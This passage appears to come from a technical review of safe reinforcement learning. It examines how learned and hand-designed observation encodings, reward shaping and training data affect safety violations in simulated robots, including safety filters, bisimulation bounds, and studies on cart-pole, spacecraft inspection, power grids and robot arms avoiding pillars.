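In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested errors that build up from one step to the next. They trained a network to estimate the worst future cost that errors within the allowed range could cause, and limited this estimate instead of the expected cost. They also constrained the pattern of rewards to make it harder for an adversary to predict. The table compares this method's average cost per episode with that of the 2022 defence trained on cost-raising errors.

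| Task | 2022 defence, cost-raising errors | TCRL, cost-raising errors | 2022 defence, linked errors | TCRL, linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 8.6 | 15.6 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, running | 4.6 | 6.6 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car, running | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each defence did best against the kind of error it was designed for. With the 2022 defence, linked errors substantially raised cost only in the two ball tasks, where results also varied widely between episodes.

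Researchers disagree about which defence is more reliable. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that encouraging smooth responses lowered the cost, while training on harmful errors gave inconsistent protection. This is nearly the opposite of the 2022 result, although the two studies used different kinds of errors. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a line of defences based on smoothness. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) aims to guarantee performance under harmful errors.

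Smoothness may be the wrong goal in front of an obstacle, because a defence that penalizes abrupt changes discourages the jump that lets a robot pass on either side. De Priester and colleagues argue that training on harmful errors can't solve this problem either if the policy has no memory. A designer could combine the approaches by keeping each direction's policy smooth and using hysteresis to switch between them, but none of these studies tested that combination.

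### When the learning target jumps

The value that a critic has to learn may be discontinuous even if the observation and the correct action are continuous. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, examined this in the cart-pole balancing task. The agent received the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, all without jumps, and the reward fell smoothly as the cart or pole moved away from the centre.

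Many agents learn Q-values, which give the total future reward for taking an action in a state and then following a particular policy. The researchers calculated these values by running the exact simulator for 1,000 steps from each of 10,000 pole angles, with the other three measurements set to zero. Neighbouring angles often had very different values, although the simulation contained no randomness.

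The jumps appeared even with a policy that always pushed left, probably because the simulation advances in whole steps. A tiny change in the starting angle can delay the pole's fall past the end of a step, and the agent then collects one more reward. With a policy that reacts to the pole, a tiny change can also reverse one push, after which the two runs may diverge.

A neural network trained on these values learned roughly their average and missed the jumps. Wissmann and colleagues used the exact equations of motion and ran 100 rounds of calculating values and training a network on them. A policy succeeded if it balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps from all 1,000 starting states, and only 28% did. The policy from round 18 succeeded, but the one from round 19 failed completely. When the researchers retrained networks on the same values from different random starts, the policies varied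 widely in quality, and the training error didn't predict which would work. Making 5% of the actions random reduced the jumps but didn't remove them.

The network had only 64 hidden units, so a larger one might have fitted the values better. But a smoother encoding could not have removed the jumps. If φ and the critic C are both continuous, C(φ(s)) is also continuous and can't equal a value that jumps.

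This experiment measured reward, but safety critics have the same problem. If a collision ends the episode with a cost of 1, the braking robot's lowest possible future cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the safety boundary. A designer can avoid this jump by training the critic to predict a margin instead, as neural reachability does. For the braking robot, the margin could be the space left after full braking, x − v²/4. At 1 m/s, this is 5 cm from a distance of 0.30 m and −5 cm from 0.20 m, where the robot is 5 cm short of the space it needs. The margin passes smoothly through zero at the safety boundary because braking is a single, continuous response. With a policy that switches between left and right, two almost identical states can still lead to very different margins.

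## Do learned encodings capture the boundary better?

A learned encoding can capture the safety boundary better than exact coordinates if its training depends on safety. Otherwise, it may leave out the hazard altogether. Mootz and colleagues tested both kinds of encoding in the ball maze described earlier, with every filter set to miss about 2% of hazards. A filter using an encoder trained on safety labels refused 16% of the safe actions, compared with 26% for one using exact positions and velocities and 30% for one using the world model's encoder.

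### What the training target preserves

Training adjusts an encoder until some prediction becomes accurate. Nothing in that process preserves information that the prediction doesn't need.

| Training target | What the encoding has to keep | What it may drop |
|---|---|---|
| The current image | Whatever fills many pixels | Small hazards |
| The next encoding | Whatever helps to predict it | Hazards that don't affect the rest of the encoding |
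| Reward | Whatever affects the reward | Hazards that have a cost but don't change the reward |
| Cost | Whatever affects the cost | Hazards too rare to matter much in training |
| Distances between states | The differences that the distance counts | The differences that it ignores |

An encoding can be enough to predict the next encoding accurately and still omit information needed to detect a failure. In the cart-pole task of *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues considered an encoder that passes on only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the cart's position and speed don't affect the pole, so future encodings can be predicted perfectly. Two simulated carts started with the same pole angle but different positions and speeds. Their encodings stayed identical, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left the opposite end after 9 seconds. A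 monitor that receives only the encoding and the actions therefore can't detect this failure.

Training an encoder to predict reward can fail just as badly. Suppose a Safety Gym robot is 2 m from its goal and earns reward only for progress towards it. In one layout a hazard lies on the direct route, and in another the route is clear. Hazards don't block the robot, so every sequence of actions earns the same reward in both layouts. An encoder trained only to predict reward can therefore give both layouts the same encoding, and a safety critic that uses only this encoding must then predict the same cost for both.

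### Distances that include cost

Bisimulation distance is a way to measure how differently two states behave. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to successors that are also close. When each action has one certain outcome, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · d(s′, t′) ],

where s′ and t′ are the next states and γ is the discount factor. When outcomes are random, the last term becomes the smallest average distance that one can get by pairing the possible successors of s with those of t. Designers can train an encoder so that distances between encodings match these distances between states.

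With reward alone, the distance between the two layouts in the example is zero. Adding |c(s, a) − c(t, a)| inside the brackets separates them. If driving forward reaches the hazard after 20 steps, the distance is at least γ²⁰, which is 0.82 for γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 for γ = 0.9. A distance with a low γ therefore almost merges states whose dangers are far ahead.

When d includes the cost term, the lowest achievable future costs of two states differ by at most d. An encoder that merges only states at distance zero therefore never merges states from opposite sides of the safety boundary. The distance can also be large between states that are physically close but on opposite sides of the boundary. At 1 m/s, the braking robot can stop from 0.30 m but not from 0.20 m. Under full braking at ten steps a second, it collides only from 0.20 m, within three steps, so with γ = 0.99 the two states are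 at least 0.97 apart. An encoding that matched this distance would have nearly ten times the contrast of one in metres, where the states are 0.10 apart.

The distance counts every difference in reward or cost under any action, including differences that don't affect what the robot should do, so the encoding may have to keep far more information than the boundary requires.

### The DeepMDP bound

Computing these distances exactly requires the true dynamics. DeepMDP, a framework that Gelada and colleagues published in 2019, instead trains an encoder together with a model that predicts the next reward and the next encoding. The same argument works for cost. Let ε_c be the largest error in the predicted cost, and ε_p the largest error in the predicted next encoding. If the model's future cost under a given policy has Lipschitz constant K, its error for any state and action is at most

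(ε_c + γ · K · ε_p) / (1 − γ).

To derive this, let Δ be the largest error in the future cost. One step contributes at most ε_c from the immediate cost, γKε_p from starting the next step at a slightly wrong encoding, and γΔ from all later errors. So Δ ≤ ε_c + γKε_p + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

The assumption about K holds if the model's cost and transitions under the policy have Lipschitz constants K_c and K_p, with γK_p < 1. K is then at most K_c/(1 − γK_p). The assumption fails if the cost jumps within a continuous encoding.

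Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be too loose to use. With both errors at 0.01, K = 10 and γ = 0.9, the future cost may be off by 1.0, which is the difference between a certain crash and no crash. Training reduces the average error over the states the agent visits. A version of the bound covers average errors, but it permits large errors in rarely visited states, which may include states near the safety boundary.

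Discrete encodings avoid the problem with jumps. If the distance between any two different codes is 1, every function of the code has a Lipschitz constant no larger than its range. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) use discrete codes in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*. They estimate the model's average errors from samples, which gives a guarantee with a stated confidence. A model checker can then examine the finite model. The guarantee is again an average over the states that the policy visits.

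### Agents that learn from camera images

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so an agent that uses a camera has to compress it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, which compresses past images and actions into a latent state, a short list of learned numbers. Its network learns to predict the next image, the reward and the cost from this state, and a safety critic uses the same state to predict future cost.

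Hogewind and colleagues trained Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three random starts per task. It learned a safe policy on nearly all of them. In a box-pushing task it stayed safe but made little progress, while agents with Safety Gym's ordinary sensors earned much more reward. They attribute this to the box blocking the camera's view while the robot pushes it.

Most of Hogewind and colleagues' comparisons are between whole learning methods, so they don't isolate the encoding. One comparison, on a single task, changes only the policy's input. The policy that received the latent state earned more reward than the one that received a short history of images and actions, and both were safe by the end of training. Predicting cost didn't make the critic accurate, however. The researchers first used the critic's predictions to set the weight on cost during training,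 but the errors were large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, so they used the actual cost of each episode instead.

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) also trained a world model to predict images, rewards and costs, and had the agent plan inside it. On five camera-based tasks, with five training runs each, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as earlier world-model agents such as LAMBDA but incurred 94.3% less cost. In a simulated Formula One task, its average cost was 0.43 per episode, against 56.4 for DreamerV3, a similar agent that ignores cost. It also earned less reward than DreamerV3 (25.3 against 32.2).

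These comparisons vary the planning and training objective as well as the encoding. In separate tests, Huang and colleagues found that the image-reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state greatly affected how much SafeDreamer could reduce cost. They suggest that a model is more likely to improve safety if it predicts safety-related states accurately.

The cost limit for camera tasks was 2 instead of 0, because the model can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a limit of 0, the planner might have rejected every plan.

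### Adding an estimate of danger to the input

Mani and colleagues came closer to varying the encoding alone. They trained a network to estimate how many steps remain until the next unsafe event, as a probability for each range of steps, and added its output to the agent's observation. The network learns from the agent's own experience and takes the same observation as input, so it adds no new sensor data and only makes information about the danger easier for the agent to use.

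A small experiment shows why this can help. An agent had to cross an island, drawn as a grid, without stepping into the water. It received an image of the whole grid, from which the distance to the nearest water can be computed. An ordinary agent with only this image learned to expect bad results everywhere and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. An agent that also received the exact distance to the water explored the island and learned to reach the goal.

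The learned estimate was tested with four safe-learning methods on four tasks, using five random starts. In all 16 combinations of method and task, the average reward or success rate rose and the average cost or number of failures fell, though some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method, failures in the pen-turning task fell from 6,667 to 4,797, and the total cost in the driving task fell from 2,715 to 1,997.

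They also varied the sensor in a Safety Gym navigation task. The table gives the results for CPO with and without the added estimate.

| Sensor | Violations per 100 training steps, without | Violations per 100 training steps, with | Reward, without | Reward, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 1.61 | 1.49 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Depth camera | 1.91 | 1.66 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Colour camera | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.5 | 8.1 |

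The agent did best with the hand-designed lidar readings, but the estimate reduced violations more with the cameras. However, violation rates varied a lot between runs with the cameras, and unlike lidar, a camera may not show everything around the robot. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of learned features from the effect of missing information.

The number of steps to the next unsafe event also doesn't determine whether a state is in the viable set. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance can no longer avoid that state, but the estimate indicates low risk because the danger is many steps away.

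### Pulling safe and unsafe states apart

Contrastive training shapes the distances between encodings directly. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, used it in grid worlds with lava. They call a state unsafe if it is in the lava or if some action leads from it into the lava. For two observations whose encodings are a distance D apart, the training penalty is

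D² if both are safe or both unsafe, and max(0, 10 − D²) otherwise.

One penalty pulls the encodings of states with the same label together and pushes those with different labels at least 3.2 apart. A second penalty trains the encoding to reproduce the image. During exploration, the program compares the current encoding with ten stored encodings of unsafe states. If the average distance is below 2.5, a separate critic checks the proposed action, and the program usually replaces the action if the critic rates it as unsafe.

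The researchers trained each agent on three maps with three random starts. An agent that ran the action check in every state had the fewest violations but never reached the goal. An agent that used the contrastive encoding to determine when to run the check reached the goal. It had more violations, though far fewer than agents without any safety mechanism. Some of the agents without a safety mechanism had policies that used encodings trained to reproduce images, so that kind of encoding alone did not keep them safe.

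This experiment also changes more than the encoding, because the safety check uses the new encoding while the policy still reads the image. This split makes sense, since an encoding that pulls all safe states together is close to the single-bit encoding discussed earlier, which is useless for navigation. The labels also suit this task better than they would most others. A warning one step ahead is enough here because the agent can always turn away from the lava, but it would come too late for the braking robot.

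### Computing the boundary inside a world model

A latent safety filter computes a safety boundary from a world model's encodings. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* introduced the method for hazards that are easy to recognize in an image but hard to write as a formula, such as a spill. It works as follows:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. Its encoder turns an image into a latent state z, and its dynamics predict the next latent state z′ after an action.
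2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for failures and positive otherwise.
3. Find a function V that satisfies V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)}.
4. While the robot is working, check each proposed action. If the value after that action would be too low, carry out the action with the highest value instead.

V is the lowest value of ℓ along the best possible future. A negative V means that the system will fail whatever it does (*When World Models Lie*, 2026), so the learned boundary is the contour V = 0. If ℓ were the braking robot's distance to the wall, V would be x − v²/4, the margin from the previous section. A latent state can have more than 500 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so researchers approximate V with reinforcement learning on futures that the world model predicts.

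A classifier gives a poor margin because it is trained only to separate failures from everything else. Its output is close to its maximum for almost every safe image and drops suddenly at the edge of failure. V therefore also stays near its maximum until just before the boundary. That may be enough for a filter that switches to a backup action at the last moment, but it gives a filter little basis for small corrections earlier.

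Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied a filter that changes the proposed action as little as needed to keep the next value at or above α times the current value, V(z), with α between 0 and 1. (They also subtract a small safety buffer from both sides, which the following example leaves out.) If α is 0.8 and the current margin is 50 cm, the next margin must be at least 40 cm, so the robot starts slowing down early. This works only if V distinguishes actions that use up a lot of margin from those that use little.

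They prove that if ℓ has Lipschitz constant L and the dynamics have constant F, with γF < 1, then the constant of V is at most

L · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γF)}.

A smooth ℓ therefore gives a smooth V. For the coasting robot described earlier, F is about 1.05, so with γ = 0.9, V can be at most 1.8 times as steep as ℓ. The theorem doesn't prove that a steep ℓ makes V steep. For that, the researchers rely on an example with a simulated car whose dynamics they knew exactly. V rated all the sampled actions about equally safe when ℓ was a classifier, but rated about half of them as less safe when ℓ was smooth.

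Nakamura and colleagues address this by penalizing steep slopes while training the classifier, which requires no labels beyond safe and failed. They also train V on actions that the robot's ordinary policy would take, because earlier versions were trained mostly on the backup policy's cautious actions. When a robot arm had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, the share of trials that were both safe and successful rose from 38% with a switching filter to 80% with their method. They changed the slope, the training data and the type of filter together, so smoothness may account for only part of the improvement.

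### When the encoding lacks the hazard

A filter can't correct for a quantity that its encoding doesn't contain, but training can make it act cautiously. In the wax experiment described earlier, a filter with only colour images usually failed to lift the pan. Kim and colleagues then trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reproduce the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

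The new encoding was no better at showing whether the wax was too hot. On a scale where 1 means that the encoding fully determines the safety label, it scored 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the original colour encoding and 0.80 for infrared. The new filter also lifted the pan earlier than the filter with an infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures. It had learned to lift the pan without learning when to do so, which was enough here because lifting is safe at any temperature, so the states that the encoding merges have a safe action in common.

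Recalibrating a filter can also make it safer without improving its encoding. In the rice-bottle task, Kim and colleagues compared a model that had touch data with one that had only images. They lowered the predicted risk at which the robot stops pouring until it spilled in 14% of full-bottle trials with either model. With an empty bottle, the robot completed the harmless motion in 60% of trials with the touch model and 18% with the image-only model.

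Mootz and colleagues used a similar calibration in the ball maze. They took 598 hazards held out of the filter's training, sorted them by predicted danger, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new hazard of the same kind then has at most a 2% chance of passing the filter, whatever the encoding. The guarantee covers only hazards like those in the data, which came from random actions, and a planner's actions may lead to different hazards.

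The table shows the results of running the same planner with each filter. The refusals come from logged data, and the other columns from 150 new episodes. The share of goals counts only episodes in which the block left a route to the goal.

| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Exact positions and velocities | 26% | 74% | 3% |
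| World model's encoding | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| World model's encoding, trained with safety labels too | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoding, trained only on safety | 16% | 72% | 7% |

Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, although Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer depend on a similar step. The other training targets may have outweighed the labels, but Mootz and colleagues trained this version only once. The separate encoder also had a different network design, so its training target may not explain all of its advantage.

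The exact coordinates contain all the information the filter needs, yet the filter that used them rejected more safe actions than the one with the separate encoding. This is probably because the boundary has a complicated shape in those coordinates, which the small classifier had to learn from scratch. With the planner, however, the exact coordinates led to fewer contacts and about as many goals. The learned encoding was therefore less cautious, but not clearly safer.

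The cart-pole study provides a cleaner test because only the training target changed. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders that compress the state to two numbers. They also trained one encoder in each pair so that a simple formula could recover the cart's position from its output. This reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 14 cm to 0.6 cm.

The researchers then estimated whether each encoding could support any safety guarantee, given how much safety varied among states with nearly the same code. They estimated that a guarantee was possible for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra target, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders they could test. This difference didn't show up in the accuracy of the world model. It didn't show up in the agents' behaviour either, since 59 of the 60 agents kept the cart on the track.

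### Choosing features or learning them

The main argument for hand-designed features is that people can inspect them. The pseudo-lidar formula shows that a near hazard may hide a farther one, and the sine and cosine of a heading have known Lipschitz constants. Kim and colleagues add that a designer who lists the state variables knows which ones the sensors don't measure, so the robot can track its uncertainty about them. A learned encoding may leave out the wax's temperature without anyone noticing.

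Designers overlook things too. Safety Gym's natural lidar could miss low objects even though its code was open to inspection. Tests can also expose some omissions in a learned encoding. A simple classifier that read the colour images of the wax had a balanced accuracy of only 63%, although it was right 87% of the time because most of the images were safe. Pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard, like those in the ball maze, test the encoding more directly.

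The best argument for learned features is that some hazards have no practical formula. It is hard to define mathematically when a bag is about to spill, but people can label pictures of spills. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is in use, without retraining the filter.

But people can label only what they recognize in the data, and the world model has to predict what leads to it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations its training data covers poorly, and the filter then relies on a predicted future that won't happen. A hand-designed distance measure remains valid in an unfamiliar room as long as the sensor still works.

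A designer can use more than one encoding. Mani and colleagues gave the agent a learned estimate of danger alongside hand-designed lidar readings. In the ball maze, the planner and the filter used different encodings, as did the best satellite and bouncing-ball agents and their shields. Using separate encodings lets each preserve what its task requires, but the designer must train and test both.

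## How much does the encoding matter beside reward and training?

In most of the few studies that count violations, the reward and the training data mattered more than the encoding. Studies that vary only the encoding usually measure reward or learning speed, which show little about where an agent places its safety boundary. The most direct evidence comes from a simulated robot arm that kept hitting two pillars even when it could observe them, but almost stopped hitting them when its reward favored keeping its distance.

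### Missing quantities and changed coordinates

Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, gave four simulated robots different observations while keeping the reward, the actions and the learning algorithm fixed. One robot balanced a double pendulum, and the others hopped, walked or ran. The three moving robots learned most slowly on average with the simplest observation, which contained only what joint sensors and a motion sensor would measure. Adding the body's height and velocity helped considerably. Like the braking robot that observes only its distance, these robots had lacked a quantity that affects what happens next. Adding the previous observation and action also helped slightly, mostly with the simplest observation.

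The robots learned about equally fast from joint angles and from the positions of their body parts in space. Contact flags, which switch from 0 to 1 when a foot touches the ground, also had little effect, although designers of walking robots often rely on them. Body positions also indicate contact, but they change smoothly, and they brought only a small gain for the running robot.

One added input, the distance travelled, made the hopping robot learn much more slowly, even though it has no bearing on how the robot should hop. Random numbers and a clock, which are also irrelevant, had no noticeable effect. Kim and Ha suspect that an irrelevant input does harm only if it dominates the early stages of learning. They used ten random starts for each observation but measured only reward and learning speed, not safety.

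### 110 spacecraft agents

In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) trained agents to fly a small spacecraft around a larger one and inspect 99 points on its surface. A point counted only if it was in view and sunlit. Every agent observed its position and velocity. Some also received one or more of three extra readings: the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the Sun, and the direction of the nearest group of uninspected points. Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the eight combinations of these readings, and 30 more with different reference frames.

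The table gives the average over the middle half of the results. Fuel use is the total change in velocity that the thrusters produced.

| Extra readings | Inspected all 99 points | Fuel use (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| Count | 4% | 56.3 | 3.3 |
| Sun angle | 16% | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Direction | 58% | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Sun angle and direction | 71% | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| All three | 48% | 5.2 | 9.0 |

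The agents with the Sun's angle and the direction earned the most reward, but those with no extra readings completed the inspection most often. In the tests, each inspected point added 0.1 to the reward and each metre per second of fuel subtracted 0.1. The agents without extra readings used about 10 m/s more fuel, which lowered their reward as much as missing ten points would have.

The reference frame mattered little. Agents completed 71% of inspections when they observed everything relative to the larger spacecraft and 74% when they observed everything relative to themselves. The frame centred on the agent gave a slight advantage early in training, which disappeared by two million steps. For position and velocity, changing the frame only reverses the signs. The distance between any two observations stays the same, so the change can't affect contrast.

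A crash ended the episode and reduced the reward by 1 point, but Hamilton and colleagues don't report how often crashes happened. A low completion rate may not mean many crashes. The agents with only the count typically flew for 275 of a possible 1,223 steps, so most of their failures must have been crashes or flights beyond the 800 m limit. Their reward of 3.3 is close to the 3.4 they would have received from points and fuel alone, which suggests that few of them crashed.

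A driving agent can also avoid collisions without completing every episode. In *Deep Q-Network Based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the best agent that observed its surroundings as a grid completed only 75% of the episodes with oncoming traffic but had no collisions.

### Studies that count violations

Some of the few tests that change the observation and count broken limits use power grids. The agent sets generator output to keep electricity cheap without any line or voltage exceeding its limit. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2024) changed one design choice at a time and trained ten agents for each version. One comparison added voltages and line loads to the observation, which were redundant because a program can calculate them from the quantities the agent already received.

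In both tasks that Wolgast and Nieße tested, agents given the redundant readings found slightly cheaper solutions but broke the limits slightly more often. The researchers had expected the readings to help agents stay within the limits. The training data had a much larger effect. Agents trained on realistic records of supply and demand did far better than agents trained on uniformly random grid states. In one task, the agents trained on random states almost never found a valid solution.

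The same researchers reached a different conclusion about redundant readings in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025). A search program varied 15 choices about the reward, data, observations and actions in 1,500 training runs on five tasks. Depending on the measure of success, only two to five choices had a statistically significant effect across all the tasks. This time, adding line loads and voltages helped agents stay within the limits, as did a heavier penalty for breaking them.

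The length of training may explain the disagreement. The 2025 agents trained for 40,000 steps and the 2024 agents for one or two million. A redundant reading gives the network a value it would otherwise have to learn to calculate, which should help most when training is short. Similarly, the spacecraft's reference frame mattered only early in training. But the two power-grid studies also differed in their tasks and methods, so this explanation remains untested.

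Results from other fields are mixed. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey on switching grid connections, found that the choice of observation had a limited effect compared with the choice of available actions. In *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms inside a learned world model, removing the cost predictor cut the share of attempts that were both safe and successful to 38%, and removing the reward for progress cut it to 3%. Adding forecasts to the predictors' input improved safety only marginally.

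The encoding mattered in *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025), where an encoder trained to reconstruct the regions where a robot could collide led to fewer collisions than one trained to reproduce the whole scene. However, the first encoder also learned to filter out noise and remove the robot's own body from the scene, so it did more than change the format.

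### Two pillars, hidden or visible

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, varied both the observation and the reward. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a goal behind two upright pillars. The pillars stood in the same places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm. Their radius was 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

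When the pillars were hidden, the agent observed only the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position. When the pillars were visible, it also observed the horizontal offset to each pillar's centre, the distance to the pillar's surface and the height of the pillar's top above the hand.

The basic reward encouraged the arm to reach the goal quickly and subtracted 0.2 for each step that the hand spent inside a pillar. The hand could pass through a pillar and continue. A second version of the reward added a proximity penalty. When the distance c between the hand and a pillar's surface was less than 0.08 m, the agent lost

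1.5 · ((0.08 − c)/0.08)²

per step. The loss is 0.375 at 4 cm and 1.5 at the surface. Hao trained 30 agents with each reward for hidden pillars and 20 with each for visible ones, and tested every agent on 50 goals. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

| Pillars and reward | Radius 0.03 m | Radius 0.04 m | Radius 0.055 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, no proximity penalty | 6.5% | 66.7% | 90.4% |
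| Visible, no proximity penalty | 13.5% | 58.2% | 83.1% |
| Hidden, with proximity penalty | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Visible, with proximity penalty | 0% | 0% | at most 1.2% |

Making the pillars visible had no statistically significant effect without the proximity penalty. Adding the penalty prevented nearly all the collisions, whether or not the agent could observe the pillars.

The agent could avoid the hidden pillars by memorizing a route around them. On average, that route passed 9.6 mm from the nearest surface without the penalty and 47.9 mm with it. The route stayed the same whatever the size of the pillars, so each extra millimetre of radius removed a millimetre of clearance. At a radius of 0.04 m, the pillars were 10 mm wider on each side, which used up the whole 9.6 mm. At 0.055 m, the agents with the penalty still had 22.9 mm left because their route had started with more clearance.

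The penalty weight determined where the learned boundary lay. In a smaller test with hidden pillars, halving the weight reduced the average clearance to 25 mm and doubling it raised the clearance to 68 mm. With double the weight, three of the ten agents never learned to reach the goal. Even the standard penalty made the route about 19% longer, and agents failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of episodes at the training radius.

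### Why seeing the pillars did not help

An observation can make a boundary learnable without giving the agent a reason to keep away from it. The basic reward was the same at 1 mm from a pillar as at 5 cm, and every extra step lowered the total reward, so the best route passed as close to the pillars as possible.

The weak collision penalty may even have made it worthwhile to go through a pillar. The largest pillar is 11 cm across and the hand moves up to 5 cm per step, so crossing it takes two or three steps and incurs a total penalty of 0.4 to 0.6. Each extra step reduces the reward by 0.05 plus the remaining distance to the goal in metres, or 0.25 with 0.2 m to go. A detour of two extra steps would therefore reduce the reward about as much as the collision. Hao considers this explanation plausible but did not test it.

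A second possible explanation is that every pillar in training had the same radius, so the distance to a pillar's surface was always 3 cm less than the distance to its centre. The agent could learn to rely on either distance, and the choice would affect its behaviour only when the radius changed. An agent that relied on the distance to the centre would hit larger pillars even though its observation showed their surfaces.

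The observation contained enough information to avoid the pillars. Hao also tested a conventional planner, which steers by a formula that pulls the hand towards the goal and pushes it away from obstacles. Given the pillars' positions and radius, the planner never collided and kept about 49 mm away at every radius, though its route was more than twice as long as the agents'.

A heavier collision penalty was not a reliable substitute for the proximity penalty. Hao raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and to 10, with ten agents at each value and the pillars hidden. The average clearance was 9.9 mm at 5 and 17.3 mm at 10. At the largest radius, only one and two of the ten agents, respectively, reached the goal without a collision in at least half of their episodes, compared with all 30 agents with the proximity penalty. But Hao did not test a heavier collision penalty with visible pillars,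 where the agent could have used its observations to avoid the penalty. The proximity penalty also raised the total penalty for a step inside a pillar from 0.2 to 1.7, so with visible pillars its effect could come partly from penalizing collisions more heavily.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of the encoding. Judging by Hao's confidence interval for hidden pillars, the share of goals reached without a collision had a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points across agents at a radius of 0.04 m. If the spread was similar with visible pillars, a comparison of 30 agents with 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 26 points, but would usually miss a difference of 10 points.

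Hao notes that the results come from one simulated task with a fixed layout, and that real collisions would stop the arm. Hao had tried ending the episode at a collision, but the agents without the proximity penalty then collided in every episode. Hao also notes the lack of a baseline that constrains expected cost. Such a method might keep a larger distance, but an indicator cost, like Hao's collision penalty, does not vary with distance outside the pillars.

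Another robot-arm study suggests that a proximity penalty isn't always necessary. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the distance to the nearest obstacle and the direction away from it. They report effective avoidance both with and without a reward term that guides the arm around obstacles. Without that term, the reward discouraged collisions only by doubling the penalty for being far from the goal during a collision. They placed the obstacles at random in training, so the agent couldn't memorize a route and had to use its observations. This may explain why their result differs from Hao's.

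### What an average cost hides

Two encodings can lead to the same average cost but very different violations. In the Safety Gym example from the first section, an agent that spends 25 steps of each 1,000-step episode in a forbidden area has the same average cost as an agent that stays in the area for one whole episode in every 40 and never enters it in the other 39.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that separates such cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It works as follows:

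1. In each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
3. Average the results over a stage of training. To focus on the worst behaviour, average only the highest values, such as the top tenth.

The first agent in the example never scores more than 0.025, while the second scores 1 in any batch that contains its bad episode.

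Eckel and colleagues compared algorithms on a task where a point has to approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step over the whole of training. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50, which correspond to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row in a 50-step episode. The figures are averages of only three runs.

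A low EMCC doesn't prove that an agent is safe. A third algorithm scored 0.19 on the same level because it took the shortest route through the forbidden area. It spent nine steps there in every episode, although the limit was five. EMCC therefore has to be read together with the total cost. EMCC also depends on batch size, since the largest value among ten episodes is usually higher than the value for one.

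The length of a violation can give a clue to which flaw in the encoding caused it. A robot that crosses the centre of a hazard with a 20 cm radius travels 40 cm inside it, but one that cuts only 1 cm into the edge travels 12 cm. An encoding that hides the hazard should cause both long and short crossings, while one with low contrast at the hazard's edge should mostly cause short ones.

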